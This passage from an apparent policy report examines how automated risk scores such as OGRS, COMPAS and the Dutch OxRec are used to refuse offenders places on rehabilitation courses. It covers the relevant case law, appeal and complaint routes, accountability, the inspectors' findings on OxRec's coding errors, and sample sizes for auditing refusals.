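The best-known American ruling, *State v Loomis* (2016), concerned sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting, and COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not examine the program's secret formula, that the score described groups and not him, and that it took his gender into account.

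The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three objections. Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in deciding whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. Reports containing a score must also include a warning to judges about its weaknesses. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

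In *Loomis*, the court approved risk scores in sentencing only as one consideration among several, so a sentence that followed automatically from a score would have failed its test. The ruling gives much less help to a prisoner who wants a course. The constitutional right to due process protects liberty, and in *Moody v Daggett* (1976) the US Supreme Court observed that eligibility for rehabilitative programmes in federal prisons does not trigger it. An American prison could probably refuse someone a course on a score alone without breaching that right, unless the refusal also affected a legally protected interest, such as time credits already earned.

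Prisoners can also challenge a refusal under equal protection, the constitutional ban on unequal treatment. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces how the courts have applied it. The US Supreme Court treats unequal impact as relevant but insufficient, so a tool is not unlawful just because it affects one race more than another. Prisoners may also struggle to get evidence. Most state tools come from private companies, and in a 2021 case from New York, the owners of COMPAS imposed strict confidentiality terms on the expert who examined it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that courts should clarify how far companies can rely on trade secrets in such cases.

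### The retroactivity argument in Louisiana

A different objection to Louisiana's parole rule is that its score requirement applies to people, such as Calvin Alexander, who committed their crimes long before it took effect. The US Constitution bars states from increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed.

The US Supreme Court has considered changes to parole rules twice. In *California Department of Corrections v Morales* (1995), it allowed a state to hold less frequent hearings for some murderers because the change created only a speculative risk of longer imprisonment. In *Garner v Jones* (2000), it said a prisoner can win by using either the rule itself or evidence of how officials apply it to show a significant risk of more time in prison.

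Louisiana's rule seems more vulnerable than either of those. It removes the chance of parole for people with a disqualifying rating, whereas the earlier rules only delayed a hearing. The cancelled hearings are evidence of its effect, as is the old board's decision to release Alonzo Allen, who had the same score as Alexander. The state's best reply is that parole was always discretionary, so nobody can show that the board would have released a particular person. The state could also argue that the score is merely a new way of measuring the risk that boards have always considered, but this argument is weak because boards used to weigh the score against other evidence. Courts do not seem to have decided whether the rule is constitutional.

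The equivalent argument would be harder to make in the UK. In *Morgan v Ministry of Justice* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed Parliament to delay the release of terrorist prisoners who had already been sentenced, because the delay changed how they served the sentence, not the sentence itself. Tightening the threshold for a course is a much smaller change than delaying release.

### Ryan's refusal under the four arrangements

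Suppose HMPPS refuses Ryan a place in December 2026, and that the law enforcement rules apply.

| Arrangement | Solely automated? | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory score | No | An open mind, a fair process and attention to equality |
| Default with override | Probably not, if his offender manager considers his case before the refusal takes effect | The same, including real willingness to make exceptions |
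| Nominal sign-off | Almost certainly | If the refusal is significant, the four safeguards, or prompt human reconsideration under the exemption |
| Score alone | Yes | The same as for nominal sign-off, and HMPPS would also be fettering its discretion |

If the score is only advisory, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Ryan could still challenge an irrational or unfair decision, but he would have no special right to a second human opinion.

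The default with override is harder to classify because the answer depends on what she does in each case. If she looks at Ryan's drug problem and decides it does not justify an exception, a human has made the decision, even though the result matches the score. If she looks only at cases that someone brings to her attention, the other refusals are automated.

The Effective Proposal Framework shows how unclear this can be. Carl's practitioner chooses what to propose, which looks like meaningful involvement. But if she never opens the second list, she has decided what he should get without considering whether to refuse him Building Choices. The statutory test concerns human involvement in "the decision", so the answer depends on whether a court treats the whole proposal as one decision or the omission of the course as a separate one. The ICO's draft does not resolve this.

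Under nominal sign-off, the offender manager has the authority to change the result but does not assess it, so the refusal fails the ICO's test. Ryan, who sees only the manager's name on the form, would find this hard to prove. But the ICO advises organisations to record how a human took part in each decision, and a service that could not produce this record would have trouble defending itself.

If the score alone decides, HMPPS cannot plausibly deny that the refusal is automated. It could still argue that losing the course is not significant for a man with a fixed release date. If that argument failed, the refusal might be lawful with safeguards, provided that it rested only on OGRS. If it also drew on OVP or the PNI, HMPPS would need a law authorising the refusal. Refusing Ryan a course by software alone might therefore be lawful under one set of eligibility rules and unlawful under another,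 even if his score and the lack of human review were the same.

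## Notice, reasons and appeal for the person refused

HMPPS does not seem to have a dedicated appeal for people refused a place on a course. Ryan would have to request a new assessment, make a complaint, go to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, ask for his data to be corrected, or bring a claim in the High Court, all of which exist for other purposes. Most of these routes can correct a mistake in his file, but none guarantees him a quick decision from somebody who can admit him despite his score.

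HMPPS has an appeal process for rehabilitation courses, but only for the organisations that supply them. Under HMPPS's *National Framework for Interventions (NFI) Policy Framework* (2023), a panel scores each proposed course out of 14, partly on whether it targets the right participants. A course needs at least 12 points to be considered for approval. A provider or developer who disagrees with the result, such as a score of 11.5, can appeal, and the chair may call another panel or refer the case to a senior board. The framework offers no similar appeal to a prisoner who scores 49%. The framework would not help Ryan anyway if he wanted Building Choices, because accredited programmes have a separate approval process.

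### Asking for a new assessment

A prisoner's simplest step is to ask his offender manager to review the OASys answers. According to the Prison Reform Trust, the prison should also give him a copy of his completed assessment if he asks, except for any sensitive information it is entitled to withhold. Reading that copy is probably his best chance of finding an error.

Prisoners on short sentences have little right to a routine review. If someone has less than two years to serve, staff do not have to review their assessment until they are close to release. Staff do not have to carry out an initial assessment in prison for some people with ten months or less to serve at sentencing, so these people may have no PNI total.

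The review before release can also come too late. The community offender manager should normally do it between twelve and two weeks before the release date. The shorter version of Building Choices takes about seven weeks, so a prisoner reviewed in the last seven weeks could not finish it in prison, even if the new answers made him eligible.

New answers would not help Ryan, because they cannot change his OGRS score.

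### Complaints and the Ombudsman

A prisoner has three months to make a formal complaint. Under HMPPS's *Prisoner Complaints Policy Framework* (2019), he should get a reply within five working days. He then has a week to appeal, and someone more senior should answer within another five working days, so the two stages together should take about three weeks. A Prisons and Probation Ombudsman flowchart for staff (2026) gives the same five-day limits.

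The person who answers the appeal has to check the facts and the relevant rules, and consider whether the original decision was fair and reasonable. The reply "must not simply repeat" the first one. HMPPS also tells staff not to use consistency as an excuse for an unreasonable decision, and anyone refused because every 47% is treated alike can cite that instruction. But a prison manager can correct an error or ask for a new assessment more easily than depart from national eligibility rules. And if Ryan has changed prisons, his new one is not generally expected to overturn a decision made at the old one.

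Carl, on the probation side, faces a slower process. HMPPS's *Probation Standard Complaints Procedure* (2014) allows five working days to tell him whether his formal complaint is eligible and another 25 to investigate it. He can then appeal to a panel of at least two people, which has 20 working days to reply. The whole process takes about ten weeks if he appeals at once, or 14 if he uses the full 20 working days allowed for appealing. The court will probably have sentenced him by then, and the procedure excludes matters that a court has decided.

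The complaint must also be about the conduct or competence of someone who works for the Probation Service, including a failure to decide. Carl could complain that his practitioner never considered an exception. If software had refused him without involving a practitioner, the service might reply that no employee had done anything he could complain about. He could answer that somebody chose to use the software that way, but he would have to argue that his complaint was allowed before anyone looked at his scores.

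Ryan and Carl can each complain to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman within three months of a final reply. According to the charity Rethink Mental Illness, the Ombudsman says within 10 working days whether he will investigate. His *Annual Report 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 5,226 complaints, of which only 198 came from people on probation. His office completed 2,150 investigations, about a third of them into lost or damaged property and similar disputes.

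The Ombudsman can recommend that HMPPS correct a record or reconsider a refusal, but HMPPS decides whether to accept the recommendation. He cannot investigate ministers' policy decisions, so it is probably harder to complain about the February 2025 rules, which the Lord Chancellor defended in Parliament, than about a threshold that officials set.

He also seems reluctant to question the content of an assessment. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *Complaint investigation summaries* include a case from the Isle of Wight in which a prisoner complained in 2025 about inaccurate information in his OASys report. Investigators found that the report included material from prosecution documents that was not relevant to a court order against him. They partly upheld the complaint and noted that staff had already acted, but they made no recommendations and said that what goes into an OASys report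 is a matter of professional assessment.

### Correcting data and going to court

Ryan can ask HMPPS to correct inaccurate personal data, and it normally has one month to respond. Factual errors, such as a wrong date or offence or another man's conviction recorded as his, are much easier to correct than an assessor's opinion. If the mistake is in the police record, he may have to ask the police to correct it. He should also ask HMPPS to recalculate his score and reconsider the refusal, because correcting a record does not by itself reopen the decision based on it.

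In a judicial review, the judge would decide whether the refusal was lawful, not whether Ryan deserved a place. Ryan would have to bring the claim promptly, and normally within three months of the refusal. Judges expect people to try a suitable complaint procedure first, but waiting for the Ombudsman may not extend the deadline. If Ryan won, the judge would usually cancel the refusal and tell HMPPS to decide again. HMPPS could still refuse him lawfully for a better reason.

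| Route | Who decides | Time | Can it change the score? | Can it change the threshold? | Can it secure the place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New assessment | Offender manager | No clear limit on answering a request | OVP and PNI, but not OGRS | No | Only if the new results qualify |
| Prison complaint | A member of staff, then someone more senior | About three weeks | Yes, if there is an error | No | Only if that person can make exceptions |
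| Probation complaint | An investigator, then a panel | 10 to 14 weeks | Yes, if there is an error | No | Only if the panel can make exceptions |
| Ombudsman | The Ombudsman recommends, HMPPS decides | 10 working days to accept or reject the case, then the investigation | By recommendation | Not if a minister set it | By recommendation |
| Data correction | HMPPS or the police | Normally one month | Yes, if a fact is wrong | No | No |
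| Judicial review | High Court judge | Up to three months to bring the claim, then the case itself | By ordering a new decision | Yes, if the rule is unlawful | Rarely |

Of these routes, only judicial review could realistically overturn the threshold, and it is probably the hardest for a prisoner to use without a lawyer.

### What an explanation has to contain

Before choosing a route, Ryan needs to know why the software refused him. The most useful ruling on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also showed her a score that suggested her credit was good, which did not fit with the refusal.

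The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, so that she could understand the decision well enough to give her side and contest it. The agency could not meet this duty just by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining.

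The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. They treated checking the data's accuracy as a separate right, which she could use by asking for the data.

The ruling interprets the EU's general data protection law and does not bind UK courts, but it is a good guide to what HMPPS would normally have to tell Ryan about a significant automated decision. Even if HMPPS gave Ryan the OGRS formula with every weight, he would still not know whether his score was based on the right criminal record.

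A notice he could use might contain the following:

| Part of the notice | Ryan's notice |
|---|---|
| Decision | The prison has refused you a place on the course that starts in five weeks. |
| How it was made | Software compared your score with the minimum. No member of staff considered your case. |
| Facts used | You are a man aged 31, serving a sentence for burglary, with four convictions or cautions. Their dates are listed below. |
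| Score and threshold | Your score is 47%. The course requires 50%. |
| What mattered most | Your record is shorter than those of most people who qualify. |
| What would have changed the result | A fifth conviction or caution over the same period would have given you a score of about 53%. |
| What you can change | Nothing you do on this sentence can raise or lower this score, unless you are convicted or cautioned again. |
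| What to do next | You can appeal within seven days, in writing or by talking to the person named here. We will hold a place for you until the appeal ends. |

OGRS adds together weighted factors, so HMPPS could calculate which factors mattered most. It would compare each of Ryan's values with that of a typical person who qualifies and multiply the difference by the factor's weight. On the illustrative weight used earlier, having four sanctions instead of five lowers Ryan's score by about six percentage points. This calculation would be harder for a system built from hundreds of decision trees, such as HART, but its operators could still rerun it with one fact changed.

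Which factor matters most depends on whom Ryan is compared with. His short record matters most if he is compared with a man who has ten convictions, but his age might matter most if he is compared with a man of 50 who has the same record. The notice should therefore state which comparison it uses.

### When there is nothing to change

The row about a fifth conviction is accurate but absurd as advice, because it means Ryan would qualify if he had committed another crime. When a score is based on static factors, most statements about what would have changed the result will have the same problem. Calvin Alexander in Louisiana could do nothing to change his score either.

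That row could still help Ryan find an error. If he knows that he has five convictions and the notice lists four, he can see the mistake and that he lost the place because of it. The notice should also list other help, such as individual work with his offender manager, because he may still be able to change his behaviour even if he cannot change his score.

Dynamic factors allow better advice, but if a notice told a prisoner that worse answers about his temper would get him onto a course, he might exaggerate. That could harm his chances of home detention curfew, temporary release or a move to lower security, because staff also use OASys when considering these, according to the Prison Reform Trust.

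An honest appeal carries the same risk. If Ryan proves that his record is missing a conviction, he also shows that he is more likely to reoffend than HMPPS thought. The correction might get him onto the course but count against him in other decisions that use the score. His notice should include a warning about this, and preferably someone who can explain what those decisions are should also talk to him before he appeals.

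Many prisoners would struggle to read even a short notice. In 2023–24, 73% of initial English assessments in prison found reading and writing at or below the level expected of an 11-year-old, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *response to the Justice Committee’s inquiry on Rehabilitation and resettlement* (2025). The figure for adults generally is 15%. HMPPS requires prisons to let people who have difficulty writing complain orally, and to accept complaints in other languages. But a prisoner who could not read the refusal might not realise he had something to complain about, so staff should explain the notice in person when they deliver it.

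Legal help is also scarce. In 2013 the government removed legal aid for most disputes about prisoners' access to courses. In 2017 the Court of Appeal found the cuts unlawful for three other kinds of prison decision, but not for decisions about courses. A prisoner with little money and a strong enough case may still get legal aid for a judicial review, but he will often need a lawyer to tell him whether he qualifies.

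### Four grounds of appeal

A refused person may be complaining about quite different things, and a reviewer needs different powers to deal with each.

| Ground | Example | Can an individual appeal cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | Ryan's record omits a conviction | Yes, by correcting the record and recalculating |
| The score was miscalculated | The software used the wrong release date or an old version of the formula | Yes for him, but other people may have the same error |
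| The score misses something material | Ryan has started taking drugs in prison | Only if the reviewer can admit him despite the score |
| The rule itself is unfair | The threshold is 50% because the prison is short of staff | No. Whoever sets the rule has to change it, or a court has to strike it down |

Two Scottish cases show the difference between a delay caused by an error and one caused by policy. In the first, a clerical mistake had kept a prisoner off the waiting list for a course. The prison corrected it, and the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (2012) obtained an assurance that he would get onto the next course. In the second, a prisoner complained that delays in getting onto courses were harming his chances of parole. The Ombudsman's *Decision Report 201508395* (2016) did not uphold his complaint, because the prison service had followed its national policy on allocating places.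 His problem may have been just as serious, but correcting his file would not have solved it because the policy had caused the delay.

Some complaints do not fit clearly under one ground of appeal. For example, OGRS3 underestimates reoffending among people in their fifties, so a man of 55 with a score of 45% could say that the score misses something material about him. But the same argument applies to everyone his age, so a reviewer who accepted it would in effect be changing the formula only for the men who appealed. The reviewer should instead ask the people who maintain the score to correct it for the whole group.

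An appeal limited to wrong data and miscalculation would cost little and need little judgement. But it would not help Ryan, because his score of 47% contains neither error. A reviewer who is to take his drug problem into account needs the authority to admit him to the course. She would also need that authority under the statutory right to human intervention, where that right applies.

### Ryan's appeal

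HMPPS does not run an appeal like the one described below, but it could. Suppose Ryan has 16 weeks left to serve when he gets his notice. The course starts in five weeks and lasts seven. The next course starts in 13 weeks and would finish after his release, so the earlier one is his last chance to complete the course in prison.

The prison sets the time limit so that the appeal ends at least a week before the start of the last course Ryan could finish before his release, which gives everyone four weeks. For a life prisoner with no release date, the prison could count back from his next parole review instead.

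The prison keeps one place on each course for people who are appealing. If nobody has won an appeal by the final week, the place goes to the next person on the waiting list. Without a reserved place, Ryan could win his appeal on day 20 and find the course full. Reserving one also means nobody receives an offer and then loses it to him, although somebody on the list has to wait longer to hear.

On day 3, an officer reads the notice aloud to Ryan and goes through the list of convictions. Ryan isn't sure whether it includes a caution he got at 17. He also thinks the software added up his score wrongly and ignores his drug problem, and that the 50% threshold is unfair. He appeals on all four points by telling the officer, who writes them down and reads them back.

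On day 7, a records clerk finds the caution on the list and recalculates the score, which is still 47%. These checks take half an hour and settle the first two points. The clerk writes to Ryan with the results.

On day 12, his offender manager sends a one-page statement of facts she had known for weeks but nobody had asked her about. Ryan has failed two drug tests since September and owes money on his wing. His earlier burglaries paid for drugs.

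The reviewer is a senior manager from another prison who had no part in the refusal. On day 15 she speaks to Ryan by video and considers whether the drug use is real, whether the score already includes it, and whether it is serious enough to make a difference. Two failed tests are good evidence, and OGRS does not include them. Ryan is only three points short, and she thinks a return to the habit behind his earlier burglaries is enough to make up the difference. She also checks that the course would help him, because a man whose only problem was addiction might do better in drug treatment.

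On day 17 she admits Ryan. In her letter she gives his drug use as the reason and explains that his score is still 47%, so that no later official mistakes her exception for a new assessment. She also refers him to the prison's drug treatment team. She has no authority to decide whether the 50% threshold is fair, so she sends that complaint to the officials who set it and tells him she has done so.

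If she had refused him, her letter would have had to explain why the drug use was not enough. He could then have gone to the Ombudsman, but the course would probably have ended before he got an answer, so somebody that close to release effectively has only one appeal.

### Staff time and the risk of a rubber stamp

Ryan's appeal might take about four hours of staff time: half an hour each for the officer and the clerk, an hour for the offender manager and two for the reviewer. That is a little over half the time staff reported spending on an initial assessment and sentence plan.

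In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the service refused 620. If one in ten of them appealed, the appeals would take 248 hours, or nearly seven weeks of one person's work. Giving all 620 a full review would take 2,480 hours, about a year and a half for one person. Checking the data of all 620 for ten minutes each would take 103 hours. The data check seems the best use of staff time, because it also reaches people who would never appeal.

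These hours might otherwise go into running courses. The benefit of appeals is also modest when the number of places is fixed, because each successful appeal moves a place from one person to another. Ryan and a man with a score of 52% would probably gain about equally from the course, so swapping them would hardly affect the number of crimes. Appeals from people who narrowly missed the cutoff are worth hearing mainly for fairness, and also because they might expose errors that affect other people. Correcting larger mistakes, such as a missing assessment or the use of another man's record, has more practical benefit.

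Appeals also favour people who can argue. A confident prisoner with a helpful offender manager may win a place on a course, while a quieter prisoner with a better case may never appeal.

The reviewer may simply repeat the score. The ban on repeating the first reply does not prevent this, because a manager can reword the refusal without looking at anything new. Heavy workloads make this more likely, and in July 2026 the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman said that prisons still lacked an incentive to focus on handling complaints early. A reviewer could reduce the risk by reading the prisoner's statement and the offender manager's evidence before seeing the score, and by answering each point the prisoner raised.

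Prisons must already monitor how often an appeal changes the answer to a complaint. If appeals never changed a course refusal, that figure would not show whether the refusals were all correct or the reviewers were careless. A prison could test its reviewers by giving them a few practice files with known errors, such as another person's conviction, and counting how many errors they catch.

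## Who answers for the system and how it is checked

Ryan's reviewer could admit him to the course, but she had to send his complaint about the 50% threshold to someone else. A service also needs officials who answer for its data, formulas and thresholds, and outsiders who check their work.

### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose Carl's violence score of 29% came from OASys answers that were two years old. Up-to-date answers would have given him 31%, enough for Building Choices. Nobody noticed, and the course never appeared on his shortlist. Eight months later he assaults a man in a pub, and when a senior manager asks why he never took the course, everyone involved has a plausible reply.

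| Who | What they could say | Duty that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Staff may make exceptions, and they decide individual cases. | Report to Parliament each year how many people the rules refuse and how many exceptions staff make |
| Official who set the threshold | It has to be somewhere, and I assumed the scores were current. | Publish the reason for the threshold and set a maximum age for the data |
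| Statisticians who built the score | It is accurate on average, and we did not choose the threshold. | State which decisions they have tested the score for |
| Team that configures the software | We entered the criteria we received. | Make the software flag old answers instead of refusing people because of them |
| Supplier | We built what the customer asked for. | Test every change on worked cases and report faults |
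| Officer who completed OASys | My answers were right when I gave them. | Update the answers before a refusal, with time allowed for it |
| Practitioner who wrote the proposal | The course was not on his list. | Look at near misses before finishing the proposal |

Most of these roles exist. The Probation Service names the Head of Effective Targeting and Enforcement as the senior owner of the Effective Proposal Framework (EPF), the software that produces the shortlist. But separate policy officials own the criteria for each course, and the ministry's statisticians own the scores. The Probation Service says that if someone disagrees with a proposal, "any complaint would not be directed at the EPF tool itself", because the practitioner makes the final decision. In Carl's case, though, the practitioner may never have seen that the course was missing from the shortlist.

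The duties in the table would help only if somebody made sure people carried them out. One official should answer for the whole process, from the data to the refusal. Even when she was not to blame for a mistake, she would have to find out what went wrong, tell Carl, and check whether the same fault had affected anyone else.

The accountability gap can be wider when a legislature sets the rule. In Louisiana, the legislature, the corrections secretary and the researchers behind TIGER all contributed to the decision to refuse Calvin Alexander, but none of them had to consider whether refusing him made sense in his case.

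### What the transparency records leave out

Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) knew of no comprehensive list of the algorithmic tools used in UK criminal justice when they surveyed them for *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*. They had to compile their own from sources such as news articles, freedom of information replies and conversations with police officers.

The government's main answer is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template public bodies use to describe their tools. In February 2024 the government announced that all central departments would have to use it, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, which also sets out exemptions. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported that central departments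 and their agencies had published 26 records in the previous few months.

The record for the Effective Proposal Framework is one of the more useful ones. It describes who sets the rules, what the supplier does and how overrides work, and it gives the number of people with accounts, about 12,100. It leaves out most of what Carl would need to judge whether the system treats people properly:

- the threshold for any course
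- how many people the software leaves off each course's list
- how often practitioners override it, and for whom
- any error rate, or any result by ethnicity, sex or age.

The criteria are in a directory that only account holders can open. The Probation Service says it tests changes on a separate version of the software before they go live, but it does not publish the results. The only risk it discusses is that wrong information might lead a practitioner to choose a course for someone who is ineligible. It does not discuss the risk of keeping an eligible person off a course, which is the error that would hurt Carl.

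The Probation Service published this record on 10 February 2025, four days before HMPPS narrowed eligibility for courses. The record contained no thresholds, so the change did not require a correction.

It also mentions two impact assessments from 2023, one on data protection and one on equality. The Probation Service argues that software applying fixed rules cannot distort officials' equality analysis of each course. That is true if the rules and data are right, but a course-by-course analysis can still miss people whom several rules exclude in combination. Publishing the assessments would let outsiders check for this.

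The Ministry of Justice does not seem to have published a transparency record for OGRS or OASys, although it has published OGRS's formula and its accuracy by group. Outsiders can therefore find out more about how the score works than about whom it keeps off courses. The ministry's *Data First* (2025) programme, which gives researchers access to linked justice data, added an OASys dataset in July 2025. Researchers could use it to study the assessments independently, but they could not measure wrongful refusals without also knowing who had been refused a course.

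HMPPS already checks another of its models more thoroughly. Once a month, software grades about 80,000 notes that prison officers write after one-to-one sessions with prisoners. According to HMPPS's *Key Work quality assurance automation*, staff regrade a random sample every month and look more closely at one or two prisons, especially where scores have changed suddenly. A prison can challenge a grade and have a person decide it, and many successful challenges would prompt a review of the model. Every 18 months, HMPPS formally considers whether to keep the model. No operational decision follows directly from these grades. HMPPS could apply the same checks to risk scores that are used to refuse offenders places on courses.

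### What the Dutch inspectors found

The most thorough recent inspection of a reoffending score comes from the Netherlands, where probation staff must calculate a score called OxRec when they advise prosecutors, courts and prisons. They used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. OxRec does not decide who gets a course, and staff can depart from it if they give reasons.

For its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) compared the code of OxRec, the probation service's risk-scoring program, with the published formula. The service had been using OxRec incorrectly since introducing it in 2018. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison. It also gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the general reoffending score.

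The service had altered the formula in other ways too. OxRec's developers built it with data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners and included severe mental illness as a factor, but the Dutch software treated everyone as if they had no such illness. The Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 factors differed from the Swedish ones. Having a job, for instance, originally meant paid work, but Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after children.

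The inspectors estimated the effect by running about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through the correct and incorrect versions. For general reoffending, the incorrect version put 21% of the combinations in the wrong risk category, and two-thirds of those were placed too low. For violent reoffending, it put 6% in the wrong category. The simulation counted rare combinations as heavily as common ones, so these percentages are not error rates for real people.

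Swapping the formulas made prisoners' risk of reoffending look too low. If Dutch prisons had required a minimum OxRec score for a course, the fault would have kept some eligible prisoners out.

The formula was public throughout, and the inspectors praised the service for being open about using it. But publishing a formula does not ensure that the software applies it correctly. Working out a few cases by hand and comparing the results with those on the screen could have exposed the swapped formulas. The inspectors found that the software had been tested too little to catch the error, and that the scores had no regular validation or data protection assessment. No single person or body was responsible, and knowledge of the algorithms was scattered across three probation organisations.

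In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score might stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score had very little effect on the result. Such a small effect was a good reason to remove the score, but OxRec still included it five years later.

Human judgement was a weaker check than it seemed. Staff agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, but they were asked for their own rating straight after seeing its score. A training podcast had also told them that their judgement without OxRec was about as reliable as tossing a coin. Staff may often have agreed for good reasons, but people who have been told this are less likely to question a score that looks wrong.

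The inspectors warned the service in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not stop using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a set of parliamentary answers, the responsible minister said staff had needed new working arrangements first. At the usual rate, staff would have used OxRec about 25,000 times in the seven months after the warning.

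The replacement was fairly simple. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), staff would keep making structured judgements, with checks such as review by a second colleague. If the service had prepared this procedure in advance, it could probably have stopped using the algorithm much sooner.

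The ministry also said that it could not tell whether the errors had led to different advice, because nobody can reconstruct what each member of staff would have thought. An automated refusal is easier to correct, because a service that has kept the data and the version of the formula can rerun every past decision and list the people who were shut out by the fault.

It is unclear whether any inspectorate in England and Wales has tested the code behind OGRS or the Effective Proposal Framework in this way.

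### Regulators and Parliament

The data protection regulator, the ICO, can investigate automated refusals, but its closest recent findings concern recruitment. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it and without the right safeguards (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*). A prison service could make the same mistake if it counted a reviewer's signature as a human decision, so a regulator should ask for evidence of what reviewers did and not rely on the service's description.

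The Prison Reform Trust's *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry on human rights* described OASys to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights as mainly a guide to professional judgement, with some algorithmic scores. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), said the committee had heard evidence of AI profiling prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. It called the law "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body co-ordinates regulation. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair asked for new legislation and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

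The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

The committee was especially worried about powerful technology companies that pass liability to the organisations using their products. That concern applies more to Michigan, which is working with an outside developer, than to OGRS, which the ministry's own statisticians built. In England and Wales, the unclear boundaries are mostly between teams inside government.

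A new AI law might not cover those teams' work. Dutch probation did not prepare for the EU's AI Act because it believed OxRec was not AI, while the inspectors classed it as a high-risk AI system. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues used the disagreement in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. The Effective Proposal Framework is further from AI than OxRec, since it only matches people against fixed rules. Carl's refusal would be the same whether or not the system counted as AI, so the duties should depend on what the system decides.

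### A minimum for any automated gate

A service that lets software refuse people should have at least the following:

1. **A named owner.** One senior official answers for the data, score, threshold and refusals together. Every refusal notice says how to reach her office.
2. **A published threshold, with a reason for each change.** If the reason is a shortage of places, the service says so and estimates how many more people it will refuse.
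3. **Validation on the local population.** The service checks the score against reconvictions among the people it actually assesses, before using it and regularly afterwards. After every software change, it also compares the output with cases worked out by hand.
4. **Error and refusal rates by group.** It publishes them every year by ethnicity, sex, age and disability, combining several years where the numbers are small.
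5. **Random human re-examination of refusals.** Reviewers look at people who never complained as well as those who did.
6. **A record of overrides and appeals.** It includes who asked, what the official decided and why.
7. **A power to suspend.** The owner and an outside regulator can each stop automated refusals, and staff have already practised the replacement procedure.
8. **Remedies for people already refused.** The service reruns old decisions after finding a fault, contacts those affected and offers them the next suitable place. If a parole panel has seen the wrong result, the service corrects it there too.

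HMPPS and the ministry already validate OGRS, publish its accuracy for several groups and monitor overrides nationally. The largest gaps seem to be the lack of published refusal rates, random checks of refusals and a plan for people wrongly refused in the past.

The last item is hard to carry out for people who have left prison. A course in the community may be a fair substitute for Ryan, but it would not remedy the extra year a life prisoner spent inside because a panel thought he had avoided a course. He might need an early parole review and compensation.

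### How many refusals to check

A service cannot learn its error rate from appeals, because the people who appeal are not typical of those it refuses. It needs a random sample. The standard formula for the size of the sample is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points,

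n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456

If reviewers check 456 refusals and find 23 that were wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. For a service that refuses 10,000 people a year, that means between 300 and 700 wrongful refusals. Halving the width of that range would require checking about four times as many refusals.

| Expected error rate | Within 3 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
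|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 456 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 384 | 864 | 3,457 |

Over a year, 456 reviews come to 38 a month. At four hours each, the time estimated for Ryan's appeal, they would take one full-time reviewer a little over a year. A national service could staff this, but a single prison could not. A service with only 620 refusals could get the same precision by checking 263, because the sample would cover a large share of the total.

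A prison that checks only a small number of refusals can miss errors. If 5% of its refusals are wrong, it has about a one in 20 chance of finding no errors in a sample of 60.

The sample of 456 also gives little information about small groups. A group that makes up 8% of refusals would contribute about 36 files, with a margin of roughly seven points, which is more than the error rate. To compare groups, the service has to check extra files from the smaller ones and adjust for those extra files when it calculates the overall rate.

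The sample must also include people like Carl, whom nobody formally refused. The Effective Proposal Framework stores its records, so the Probation Service could probably list everyone for whom it did not show Building Choices. Prisons would need another way to identify people who want a course before release planning starts.

Reviewers can check each file for errors and for important facts that the score ignores, but they will miss some faults. If they catch only half, a true error rate of 10% will look like 5%. Two reviewers should examine some files separately so the service can see how often they disagree.

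### Automatic admission and human refusal

A softer design would let software admit people but not refuse them. Anyone scoring above the threshold would get a place or join the waiting list. An official would decide on anyone below it and give reasons for any refusal. For people on probation, a court has to impose the course, so admission would mean a recommendation to the court.

This nearly reverses the present arrangement in England and Wales, where refusals are more automatic than admissions, and Louisiana's rule, under which officials have discretion only to refuse. Its appeal is that human attention goes to the people who stand to lose something.

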